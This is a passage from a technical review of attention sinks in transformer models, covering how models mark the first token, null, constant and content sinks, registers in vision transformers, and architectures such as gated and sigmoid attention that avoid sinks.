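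Sinks can form without this efficient amplifier. When the same group trained models with purely linear feed-forward blocks, or with more attention layers in place of those blocks, the largest activations reached only about 640 to 690 instead of 3,818, and they built up over several layers. Yet the sink rates were 59% and 74%, compared with 46% in the standard model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also cites work by Park and colleagues, who avoided the usual outliers by replacing the standard optimizer when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

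### From a long vector to a key that queries match

Before each attention block, the model normalizes every vector to a fixed length:

$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{d} \, \frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, two of size 1,000 and the rest of size 1. Its length is about 1,416, so normalization multiplies every coordinate by 64/1,416, or about 0.045. The two large coordinates become 45 and the others shrink to 0.045. In an ordinary token with every coordinate of size 1, they would stay at 1. Normalization thus removes most of what distinguishes one token with massive activations from another.

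Massive activations are close to constant across inputs. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that setting them to zero severely harms a model, but setting them to their average over many texts changes almost nothing. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes them as fixed but important biases. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the whole vector of a token with massive activations keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers and across different inputs.

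A head multiplies this near-constant vector by its key matrix. Only a few of the vector's coordinates matter, so the resulting keys usually vary in only one or two dimensions, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found. Training can then shape a head's queries so that they match this fixed key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens, which makes the first token a sink in that head. Other heads have queries about equally far from both kinds of key, and they spread their attention according to content.

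The same nearly fixed input also makes it easy to learn the short value vector that a no-op head needs, because the value matrix only has to map that one vector close to zero and can map ordinary tokens as before.

If normalization works as described, making the massive activations larger should not strengthen the sink, because the normalized vector is already nearly constant. Training without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, supports this. The largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while the sink rate fell from 46% to 34%. Some models still have sinks without massive activations, so these activations are only one way to mark a token.

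### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 small marks its first token with parts that Llama does not have, including its learned position vectors and the constant that each head adds to its queries, the query bias $b_Q$. Multiplying out the score that position *i* gives position *j* yields one term that does not depend on *i* at all:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j* and $W_K$ is the key matrix. A large $\Delta_1$ raises the score of the first token by the same amount for every query. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that $\Delta_1$ is much larger than $\Delta_j$ at other positions, and they traced this to the first feed-forward block. The block turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with extreme values in three coordinates. In most heads of the later layers, the key matrix and the query bias together give a large weight to exactly these coordinates.

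They tested the explanation on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, split equally among ordinary language, mathematics and code. The table shows how much attention the second half of each text gives to the first position, averaged over layers 4 to 11.

| Intervention | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the vector for position 2 | 1.7% |
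| Exchange the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Exchange their raw position vectors at the same point | 55.7% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 28.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9% |
| Set key weights for the three extreme coordinates to zero | 36.7% |
| Set key weights for three random coordinates to zero | 56.3% |

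Exchanging the raw position vectors at the output of the first feed-forward block changes nothing, while exchanging the processed signals there almost eliminates the sink at the first position. Later layers must therefore rely on the signal that the feed-forward block produces. Zeroing the embedding shows that the identity of the first token is irrelevant.

The known circuit is incomplete, because a substantial part of the sink survives when either the query bias or the three key weights are set to zero. The researchers have not identified what sustains it. Skipping all feed-forward blocks is also a crude test, because it disrupts much more than the position signal.

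Llama 2 has no query bias, and its rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, without adding anything to the residual stream. Its first token stands out because it can attend only to itself, whereas in GPT-2 a learned position vector marks the first token. In both models, an early feed-forward block then amplifies the difference into extreme values in a few coordinates, which the key matrices respond to.

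### Secondary sinks in the middle layers

Feed-forward blocks can also mark tokens much later in the network and far into a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such tokens in long solutions to mathematical problems. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 of one solution looked ordinary up to layer 22. Then their residual stream vectors became orders of magnitude longer and their keys and values became shorter, as happens at BOS.

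The feed-forward block of layer 22 causes the change. At its input, the vectors of 75 such tokens were barely aligned with the BOS vector, but at its output they pointed in almost exactly the same direction as BOS. The researchers had selected these tokens for their similarity to BOS, with a cosine above 0.95, but that criterion doesn't determine which block produces the similarity. When the researchers fed the main components of the tokens' inputs through the block one by one, the outputs also pointed in that direction.

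When the block writes a longer vector, the token attracts more attention and remains a sink for more layers, from 2 up to 22. Secondary sinks get less attention than BOS and appear at the depth where attention to BOS is weakest. Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks compensate for this weakness. The depth is consistent with that idea, but the researchers did not remove either kind of sink to see whether the other became stronger.

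Wong and colleagues examined 11 model families and found secondary sinks in several generations of Qwen and models derived from them, but not in others such as Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama. The sinks were absent or very weak in small base models and clearer in versions with extra training on mathematics. Most are tokens with little meaning of their own. Unlike BOS, such a token could hold content from earlier in the text, but its vector points in a nearly constant direction, so heads can receive little of that content from it.

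The heavily attended tokens that Cancedda found in Llama 2 13B do not fit this description, because their vectors are almost at right angles to that of BOS. A model may have several kinds of heavily attended tokens, and we cannot tell from high attention alone how a token attracts it.

### Changes before a sink forms

In some models, the layer where the first-token sink appears varies from prompt to prompt. Yang and Song used this variation to look for early signs of a sink. For each prompt, they collected the vectors of all tokens in a matrix, subtracted the average vector and computed the singular values, which show how the differences between tokens are spread across directions. These singular values differ from Cancedda's, which depend only on the unembedding matrix and so are the same for every prompt.

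They then tried to predict whether a sink would form in the next layer, comparing prompts within the same model and at the same depth. Current attention alone gave an average precision of 0.857 (1 is perfect), and adding the singular values raised it to 0.913. In stricter comparisons, the signal was clearest two to three layers before the sink. But the strength of the prediction varied between sets of prompts, and on a new set for Qwen3 the improvement at exactly two layers was no longer statistically clear.

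The timing in Qwen3 is a problem for the view that massive activations come before sinks. The massive activation appeared at layer 6 for all 50 prompts. In 40 of them the sink formed at layer 7, as that view predicts, but in the other 10 it formed at layer 3. In those 10, at least half of the heads already attended strongly to the first token three layers before the massive activation appeared, so something else must have marked the token by then.

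Yang and Song also changed the singular values after a layer had computed its attention, then measured the sinks in later layers. They shifted the values in the direction that normally precedes a sink and compared this with a shift in the opposite direction. Later sinks became slightly weaker in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but stronger in GPT-OSS. Random changes of the same size had less consistent effects. The arrangement of token vectors therefore influences sinks, but the early change is not simply a first step towards a sink, because its effect differed in direction between models.

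### Sinks as reference points

Ruscio and colleagues offer another reason why a model would mark a token. Attention works by comparing directions, they argue, and comparisons in a space with thousands of dimensions need fixed points. If "mouse" and "cat" both relate to BOS, the model can relate them to each other through it. They distinguish three arrangements:

- In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the first token is the single reference point.
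- In Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2, several tokens share the role, including commas.
- In BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, the reference shifts between the beginning and the end of the text as depth increases.

They link these arrangements to position encoding. Under standard rotary encoding, the first token receives no rotation, which they believe gives it a privileged status. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 use a variant with slower rotation, which weakens that privilege. As evidence, they show that attention in the three groups forms networks with different shapes. They also find that sinks emerge very early in the Pythia models' training, well before performance levels off.

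The account usefully tries to explain where sinks form, and a fixed key does give every query a common standard. However, the argument from rotation is weak. Position affects a rotary score only through the distance between two tokens, so shifting all positions equally leaves every score unchanged, and the first token would remain a sink even if the model rotated it. Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks in CodeLlama, which uses slow rotation, so slow rotation alone does not produce several sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues also note that sinks form even in models without explicit position encoding.

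The evidence also shows where attention goes more than how the model uses it. If most attention goes to one token, any network drawn from the attention weights will look like a star with that token at the centre, whether or not the model uses it as a reference. Ruscio and colleagues also suggest that attending to the reference token rotates other vectors into a shared orientation. This rotation cannot be essential in strong sink heads, at least in the Qwen3 models where Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero without any loss.

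The only part of the reference-frame account that holds up is the idea that a head measures all other matches against a fixed key. This key acts as the threshold that a sink sets in the implicit gate, so this version of the account describes the same computation as the no-op account.

### What the marking explains

Tracing the mark explains how a trained model makes a sink but not why training produces one, as Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge for their GPT-2 circuit. Cancedda adopts the explanation proposed by Xiao and colleagues, that sinks absorb attention that is not useful elsewhere. GPT-2 and Llama produce the same attention pattern through different mechanisms, and on some Qwen3 prompts the pattern appears before any extreme activation. This suggests that training favours the pattern itself, rather than dark signals or massive activations, and that the mechanism depends on the components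 available in the model.

It is also unclear why the mark in Llama 2 should be dark. Cancedda reasons that whatever a head brings in from the sink should disturb the next prediction as little as possible. But the sink's normalized residual stream vector is first multiplied by the head's value matrix and its part of the output matrix, and the result can point in any direction, dark or not. A short value vector prevents the disturbance whether or not the mark is dark.

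The dark directions may just be convenient, because a huge vector there interferes with little else that the model has to represent. The results of Kuleshova and colleagues make this less obvious, since ordinary tokens in Qwen3-8B use the same kind of directions to retrieve information from the context. One could test Cancedda's reasoning directly by measuring what share of the sink heads' output to other positions lies in dark directions. If that share is no higher than for other heads, the darkness of the mark does not protect the predictions at those positions.

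## Sinks that pass something on

The no-op account fits heads whose sink contributes almost nothing, but experiments by Fu and colleagues indicate that some heads in Qwen3-8B do use the first token's value vector. A sink that contributes something may add the same vector whatever the input, or it may pass information about the input to other tokens, and the attention map looks the same in both cases.

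### Null, constant and content sinks

A null sink has a value vector close to zero. A constant sink has a longer value vector that is nearly the same for every input, so it works like a bias, a fixed vector that the head adds to its output. A content sink has a value vector that depends on the input, which lets a head send information from one position to many others.

Two changes to the value vector, with all attention weights left alone, tell these types apart:

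| Type of sink | Value vector set to zero | Value vector taken from the sink of another input |
|---|---|---|
| Null | Little change | Little change |
| Constant | Large change | Little change |
| Content | Large change | Large change, towards the result for the other input |

Blocking attention to the sink cannot replace these tests, because it can do damage whatever the type.

Each head has its own value matrix, so the same token can be a null sink in one head and a constant sink in another. If a language model's input always starts with BOS, the causal mask prevents that token from being a content sink.

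A constant sink can still help pass on information. Its attention weight differs between positions, so its vector can mark some tokens but not others.

### A toy no-op and a toy broadcast

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks to see what kind of sink each would produce. One task requires a no-op, and the other requires what they call a broadcast, in which many tokens receive the same sizeable vector from one position.

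In the no-op task, a single head reads 32 random vectors. It should output zero for each vector whose dot product with a fixed direction is positive and reproduce the others, so a head that always outputs zero fails. In all the runs, training produced a sink with a value vector near zero rather than a set of value vectors that cancel out.

The sink formed fastest when about half of the tokens required a zero output. It also formed when the head only had to shrink its output at those tokens, a weaker requirement than the one in Ran-Milo's proof.

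For the tests on the value vector, Fesser and colleagues used a variant of the task with a dedicated token that is the same in every input. At some positions the head should add nothing, and at the others it should cancel the token's own vector. The trained head gave the dedicated token 99.3% of its attention where it should add nothing and 1.2% at the other positions. After multiplication by the output matrix, the dedicated token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

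| Change at the sink | Task error | Output change where the head should add nothing | Output change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Value vector set to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Value vector of an ordinary token | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Attention to the sink blocked | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

This is the pattern of a null sink. The third row also shows that the attention is real, because a normal value vector in that place passes directly to every position that attends to it.

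The broadcast task uses a two-layer transformer. In each sequence of 32 random vectors, the source is the one that best matches a fixed direction, so its position varies. Every token must add a rotated copy of the source to its own vector. In one trained model, the first layer sent the source to the tokens, which then attended mostly to themselves in the second layer. The source's value vector was about as long as those of other tokens.

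In the model used for the interventions, the two layers gave the source average attention weights of 93% and 97%. The researchers replaced the source's value vector in one layer at a time. They then measured the error against both the correct answer for the sequence and the answer that would be correct if the message came from another sequence, the donor.

| Source's value vector | Layer 1, own answer | Layer 1, donor's answer | Layer 2, own answer | Layer 2, donor's answer |
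|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.048 | 1.914 | 0.048 | 1.914 |
| Set to zero | 4.365 | 6.885 | 3.073 | 3.150 |
| From the donor's source | 0.102 | 1.868 | 1.949 | 0.230 |
| From an ordinary donor token | 0.255 | 1.888 | 2.013 | 2.123 |

In layer 2, the donor's value vector carried the donor's message to all tokens, so the source is a content sink there. In layer 1, setting the value vector to zero did even more damage than in layer 2, but swapping in the donor's vector hardly changed the result. The model needed something at that position, but not that particular message. Someone who had only tried zeroing would have wrongly concluded that layer 1 carries the message too.

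### What vision transformers broadcast

To look for both kinds of sink in pretrained models, Fesser and colleagues used two measurements. One is the length of the sink's value vector relative to those of ordinary tokens. The other is the stable rank of the update matrix *U*, which has one row for each token and contains what the head adds to it:

$$\operatorname{sr}(U) = \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|U\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

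The $\sigma_m$ are the singular values of *U* in descending order. If every row is a multiple of one vector, only one singular value is nonzero and the stable rank is 1. When a sink gets at least 1 − ε of the attention from every token, each row differs from a multiple of $v_s$ by at most ε times the length of the longest value vector. A sink with a value vector of ordinary length therefore produces a stable rank close to 1. With a null sink, the other tokens' small contributions can dominate the update.

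In DINOv2-G, the largest of Meta's DINOv2 image models, the sinks fell into two groups on these measures. The sinks with very short value vectors, described earlier, were mostly in the early and middle layers. Sinks in the deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and a stable rank of about 1. A CLIP image model from OpenAI also had both groups.

The position of the sinks also changes with depth. In several of these models, the [CLS] token attracts the most attention in the early layers, and image patches attract the most in later ones. Sinks are also specific to certain heads. In DINOv2-L, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

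Within one image, a constant sink and a content sink both add multiples of a single vector, so a normal value norm and a stable rank of 1 cannot distinguish them. The interventions can, because they test how much the output depends on the sink's particular value. For the deeper sinks, setting the value vector to zero or blocking attention to the sink substantially changed the final patch vectors. Replacing the value vector with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from another image, changed them much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value.

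Most of the broadcast sinks tested therefore act as constant sinks. They add largely the same thing for every image, but the network depends on it, so they are not pure no-ops. Only the toy task gives clear evidence of a sink that broadcasts content.

The measurement covers only the final vectors of the patches, so it could miss a sink that passes image-specific information mainly to [CLS]. All the pretrained models tested were vision models without a causal mask, and the proportions of null and constant sinks may be quite different in language models.

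### Registers

The idea that sinks broadcast information goes back to the outlier patches in vision transformers, which hold information about the whole image. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues suggested that the network uses these patches to gather global information and pass it on. They added registers to the input, which are learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image, so that the network could use them instead of patches.

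In a DINOv2-G model with four registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers received most of the attention that would otherwise go to sinks at patches and [CLS]. The same two groups appeared among the register sinks. Most had very short value vectors, and a smaller group had value vectors of normal length and a stable rank of about 1. Registers move sinks to a harmless place without removing them, and they seem to serve mainly as a place to put attention.

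Moving sinks from image patches to registers helps with some tasks. Fesser and colleagues trained three image models with four registers and three without, then fitted simple linear classifiers to their outputs. Accuracy at naming the main object was almost the same, 69.3% with registers and 69.4% without. In segmentation, where the classifier labels every part of the image, the score rose with registers from 0.166 to 0.187 on one dataset and from 0.438 to 0.499 on another. This fits the view that a patch loses local detail when the network turns it into a sink, since segmentation depends on individual patches.

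Outlier patches can hold global information even though most broadcast sinks add a constant, because the two findings concern different vectors. A classifier that reads a patch's residual stream can use anything stored there, but a head passes on only what its value matrix extracts. A patch can therefore store a summary of the image that its sink heads never send to other patches.

### Catch, tag, release

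A language model's first-token sink is null or constant, but sinks at later positions could hold content. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that these later sinks "catch, tag, and release" tokens. A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and the head adds the sink's value vector to each of them as a common tag. The tagged tokens continue through the residual stream, where a later layer can find them by their tag.

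The proposal that some sinks pass something on leaves the no-op reading in place for the first token. The published version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, also separates the first token, which is a sink in every prompt, from punctuation, which becomes a sink only in some prompts. The proposal addresses a gap in the no-op reading, because if sinks only absorbed unneeded attention, a head would have no obvious use for several.

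A small worked model shows how a tag can be useful. The input is a list of numbers with one separator at a varying position, and the task is to average the numbers after the separator. Each number *x* becomes the vector (*x*, −1), and the separator becomes (0, −*s*) with a large *s*. The first coordinate holds the number and the second is reserved for the tag. The model then works as follows:

1. In the first layer, a number's score for the separator is *s*, and its score for another number *x′* is *xx′* + 1. As *s* grows, every number after the separator gives it nearly all its attention. Numbers before the separator cannot attend to it because of the causal mask.
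2. The value matrix drops the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator passes on (0, *s*). Numbers after it become about (*x*, *s* − 1), while the second coordinate stays small for all earlier numbers.
3. In the second layer, the last number's score for any token is roughly proportional to *s* times that token's tag. Only the tagged numbers keep any weight, and they share it equally. The value matrix reads out the first coordinate, which gives the required average.

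The separator in this model is a constant sink. Its value vector is (0, *s*) for every list, and the information is in which numbers receive it. A sink can therefore be essential for sorting tokens into groups even if it holds no content of its own.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan prove that a particular choice of weights computes the average as *s* goes to infinity. This shows that this mechanism is sufficient for averaging. They write that they prove tasks like averaging require it, but the theorem does not show that. Ran-Milo, by contrast, proved that sinks are necessary in the trigger task.

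The evidence from a real model comes from Phi-3 Medium, an open language model from Microsoft. One head in layer 3 has two sinks. The researchers coloured each token according to the main directions of variation in the head's output, and the tokens formed groups that matched the sink they attended to. They also saw similar groups in the residual stream at layer 17.

Any head with two sinks should produce groups like those in layer 3 if the sinks' value vectors are nonzero and differ from each other. The groups are still evidence against that head being a no-op. The groups in layer 17 are weaker evidence, because tokens that attend to the same sink also come from the same part of the text and may resemble each other for that reason.

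Zhang, Khan and Papyan also compared ways to prune the model (set many of its weights to zero to make it smaller). Their own method, OATS, keeps an extra low-rank part of each weight matrix, which acts along only a few directions. When they deleted this part from the query, key and value matrices of one layer, the sinks in the head they examined disappeared. Wanda and SparseGPT, two common pruning methods without such a part, lost a sink that OATS preserved.

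With half of the weights removed, all three versions scored about equally on MMLU when the prompt contained no worked examples. Their scores diverged as the researchers added examples, up to five, and the SparseGPT version did not improve. The researchers attribute this to the loss of tags that separate one example from the next. However, the pruned models differ in many other ways, and neither comparison changes only the tags. Giving the tokens of one example the tag of another would show whether later layers use tags to keep examples apart.

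The proposal also does not fit all later sinks. The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found in Qwen models point in almost the same direction as BOS, so after normalization their value vectors must be nearly identical. A token would receive the same tag from any of these sinks, so the tag could not help tell sections of a text apart.

### Heavily attended tokens in generated answers

Research on hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model, has also found later tokens with long value vectors. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) calculated the average attention each token receives from later positions in every head. They gave the highest of these averages to a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is false.

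The most attended token was almost always in the prompt, typically BOS. Lower-ranked tokens were more often part of the generated answer, especially for school mathematics problems. The classifier relied most on tokens with unusually long value vectors. In Llama 3.2 3B, it relied most on the middle layers, where attention outputs also tended to be longer for false answers than for true ones.

These tokens are clearly not null sinks, but this is only weak evidence for content sinks. The ranking always produces a second and a third token, even in a head where only BOS attracts unusual attention. The classifier also uses only how much attention a token gets, not what the token passes on. Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the association does not show a causal link.

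### Sink values that point away from content

Two geometric studies from 2026 found that the direction of a sink's value vector is not random, even though the vector is short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured value vectors in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The first token's vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary token's in the same head. Its median cosine with ordinary value vectors was between −0.1 and −0.2 in all five models, whereas ordinary value vectors had a median cosine with one another of about 0.1 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in Gemma.

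Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with a cosine of about −0.2 between the first token and later ones and about 0.2 among the later ones. They propose that the sink cancels weak signals. A head with nothing to contribute still gives many tokens a little attention. Because these tokens' value vectors share a direction, their small contributions add up, and a sink that points the other way can offset them.

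The length of a head's output shows how much this can achieve. Let *m* be the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by their relative attention, and let α be the sink's weight. Then

$$\|o\|^2 = \alpha^2 \|v_s\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\, v_s \cdot m + (1-\alpha)^2 \|m\|^2$$

Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, while the sink's value vector has length 1 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. An equally weighted average of many ordinary vectors then has a length of about 4.5. The sink's vector has a cosine of about −0.45 with this average, so it opposes the direction the ordinary vectors share much more strongly than any single token's vector.

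In this example, the output is shortest when the sink gets 88% of the attention. Its length is then 0.8, compared with 1.0 when the sink gets all the attention. At 88%, the sink cancels about three quarters of what the other tokens add along their shared direction, but it also adds a fixed component at right angles to that direction. A null sink, whose value is zero, would give an output of length only 0.54 at the same share. The sink's vector gives a shorter output than a null sink only when its share of the attention is below 80%.

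Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed in Llama 3.1 8B that the output is shortest at a sink share clearly below 1, and they treat this as a sign of active suppression. By the formula, the minimum lies below 1 whenever $v_s \cdot m$ is smaller than $\|v_s\|^2$. This holds even when $v_s$ is orthogonal to $m$, so a minimum below 1 does not by itself show that the sink opposes the content. The negative cosines are better evidence that it does.

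They also shortened the first token's value vector step by step in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily as the vector approached zero. The model's predictions therefore depend on the sink's contribution. The experiment does not show that the contribution's particular direction matters, because later layers could depend just as much on a constant sink pointing anywhere else. A vector of the same length in a random direction would be a suitable comparison.

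They also observed that weak head outputs all moved into the cone around the average value direction once the sink's vector was zero. This is nearly unavoidable because, without the sink, an output is a positively weighted sum of ordinary value vectors, and if most of these lie within a cone, their sum usually will too.

Mudarisov and colleagues interpret the opposed direction as a learned subtraction rather than a pure no-op. They also found that in Gemma 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, the first token has the largest product of attention weight and value norm in at least half of the heads. This does not rule out a no-op in those heads, because the sink can be the largest contributor even when the head's output is close to zero. For example, a sink with 95% of the attention and a value vector a tenth of the usual length contributes 0.095 of that length, while another token with a value vector of the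 usual length can contribute at most 0.05.

The no-op account predicts something close to subtraction, as the cancelling BOS vector in Guo and colleagues' simplified model shows. A head can never push its leftover attention on content tokens to zero, so it comes closer to adding nothing if the sink's value opposes the content. The geometric studies therefore correct the claim that sink values are merely small, but they still suggest that the sink's purpose is to keep unwanted content out of the residual stream.

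This would also reconcile the perplexity result with Fu and colleagues' Qwen3 experiments, where deleting the first token's value vector did no harm in strong sink heads but hurt performance when applied to all heads. Cancellation should matter most in heads that leave a fair amount of attention on other tokens.

### Models that take images, sound and video

Sinks can also form on image tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports them in seven of ten models that read images and text. In the layer where these sinks are strongest, they hold between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image, compared with at most 12% in the other three models. Whether they form depends largely on the underlying language model. Models built on Qwen3, Mistral or Gemma 4 have them, while InternVL3-8B, built on Qwen2.5, does not.

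A sink on an image token is therefore not evidence that this part of the image matters. What the sink contains may depend on where it forms. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* cites work by Luo and colleagues in which sinks from the image encoder hold a coarse summary of the scene, unlike those that form in the language model.

The same paper argues that in models for video, sound and text, the sink's value vector is a shared bias that guides the whole computation. As evidence that sink heads are not idle, the researchers removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni and tested the model on questions about things that are only seen or only heard. Removing one head, which gives the sink 76% of its attention, raised the scores on two parts of the test by a combined 1.4 points, while removing another, which gives it 78%, lowered them by a combined 3.9 points.

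A high sink share evidently does not make a head dispensable, but this result doesn't show what the sink passes on. A head with an average sink share of 78% may be fully active at a few important positions and do nothing elsewhere, as the no-op account holds. Setting the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero removed most of the attention to the sink and lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 65.8% to 61.3%, but one would expect this drop whether the sink is null or constant.

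The researchers tested the value vector more directly by rotating head outputs. They strengthened the part of each output along the sink's value vector and kept the output's length the same. Scores on three parts of the benchmark rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points. If the sink were null, the direction of its tiny value vector should not matter, so this result favours a constant sink. A refined version of the method, combined with a change to the causal mask, improved 20 of 21 results across three models and left one unchanged. However, most gains were below one point, and the researchers chose the rotation strength separately for each model family.

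The change to the causal mask is the most informative of these experiments. In an earlier test, the researchers let the sink tokens attend to the whole input, later tokens included, in all but the first few layers and the last. This could have turned a sink at the first position into a content sink, but its head outputs stayed nearly identical and accuracy rose by at most 0.25 points. The result fits how massive activations work, since normalizing a vector that contains them leaves very little of its other components.

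In ordinary language models, a sink can broadcast content to other tokens if someone adds that content to it. *SinkTrack* (2026) describes a method that adds information about the context to the BOS vector while the model runs. This measurably changes the value vectors of BOS but leaves the ordering of its attention weights largely intact, so the positions that already attend to BOS receive the added information. The causal mask prevents models from using BOS this way on their own.

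## Models trained to do without sinks

Several groups have trained models that form almost no attention sinks and predict as well as standard models, or slightly better. Sinks can therefore be replaced, and comparing the designs shows what must replace them.

### A null option inside softmax

The smallest change adds a constant to the denominator of the softmax function. With $z_{ij}$ for the score that position *i* gives token *j*, the attention weight becomes

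$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l \le i} e^{z_{il}}}$$

Evan Miller proposed the version with *b* = 0, which adds exactly one to the denominator, in a 2023 blog post. The weights on the tokens then sum to less than one. Their total is

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = \sigma\Big(\ln \sum_{l \le i} e^{z_{il}} - b\Big)$$

This is the implicit gate of a null sink, except that the constant *b* replaces the sink's score. The head behaves as though the text contained one more token, with score *b* and a value vector of zero.

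Adding 1 to the softmax denominator has little effect in a long text unless the model adapts its scores. If 1,000 tokens all score 0, they still receive 99.9% of the attention. To reduce that to 3%, the model has to lower all 1,000 scores to about −10.4. If the added term is instead e^*b*, with a learned *b* of 10.4, the scores can stay at 0.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models learn a separate score *b* for each head. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that this removes the sink from the real tokens and that massive activations disappear too. However, Yang and Song still measured first-token sinks in gpt-oss, so *b* may not absorb all the surplus attention.

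A related design gives each head a learned key whose value vector is fixed at zero, so the score of this null option can vary with the query. In small models trained on 5 billion tokens, this lowered the sink rate at the first token from 18% to zero, and 73% of heads formed a sink at the added key instead. Validation loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the standard model.

Attention moved back to the first token when the added key had a longer value vector. With a fixed value vector of length 20, only 1.5% of heads had a sink at the added key and 26% had one at the first token, again at almost the same loss. Sinks in these models evidently form at a position that adds nothing to the output, and it matters little whether that position holds a real token.

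Su and colleagues classify modified softmax functions as methods that remove the cause of sinks, separate from methods that provide a replacement. The added constant fits better among the replacements, because it is a null sink that no longer occupies a token.

### Weights that need not sum to one

Sigmoid attention applies the sigmoid function to each score separately. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, but the weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a head can give every token almost no weight. ReLU attention also allows this, and a model that uses it can solve Ran-Milo's trigger task without a sink.

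In the same kind of small model as above, sigmoid attention gave a sink rate of 0.4% and a loss of 3.70. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum raised the sink rate to 30% and the loss to 3.74. The two models differ only in whether the weights must add up to one, so the comparison is the clearest evidence that this constraint itself produces the sink. At 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45% to 2.5% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

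Without the constraint that attention weights sum to 1, attention outputs can be too large early in training. If all scores start near 0, each sigmoid weight is about 0.5, so the weights on 4,096 tokens add up to about 2,048. Qiu, Huang and colleagues attribute the unstable training of sigmoid attention to such large initial outputs.

### Gated attention

Gated attention keeps softmax and multiplies its result:

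$$\tilde{o}_i = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot o_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalized residual stream vector at position *i*, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the factors are close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of where it attends. Su and colleagues trace the idea to *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), which introduced the gate so that a head could leave the residual stream unchanged without needing extreme attention scores. They also report that Alibaba uses this kind of gate in the production models Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5.

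*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive comparison. It covers more than 30 designs, tested mostly in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models in the table have 15 billion parameters, with about 2.5 billion active for each token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation, average over layers | Perplexity | MMLU |
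|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| One factor per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One factor per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Same factors for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On value vectors instead of outputs | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Same factors for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Factors limited to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

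A gate with one factor per coordinate cut attention to the first token in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 52.9 to 55.3. Extra parameters don't explain these gains, because ungated models with up to 400 million more parameters still had perplexities of 5.95 to 5.98. The gain was smaller in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Compared with an ungated model of equal size, its perplexity was 6.13 instead of 6.18 and its MMLU score was 59.6 instead of 59.1.

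Gated models also trained more stably at high learning rates. In one setting with 48 layers and a trillion training tokens, the standard model diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated model reached its best perplexity at that rate.

The better predictions do not come mainly from the absence of sinks. The model whose heads share a gate still places 30% of its attention on the first token, yet its perplexity is almost as low as that of the model with one factor per head. Another variant, which has no gate but rescales each head's output to a fixed length, achieved about two thirds of the full improvement, with a perplexity of 5.847.

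Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to nonlinearity. Without a gate, a head's value matrix and its part of the output matrix amount to a single linear map, so a nonlinear step between them lets the head compute more. The researchers also use nonlinearity to explain the improvement from a gate that applies the same factors to every input. But multiplying by constant factors is linear, and the output matrix could absorb them, so this improvement must come from how training proceeds or from chance differences between runs.

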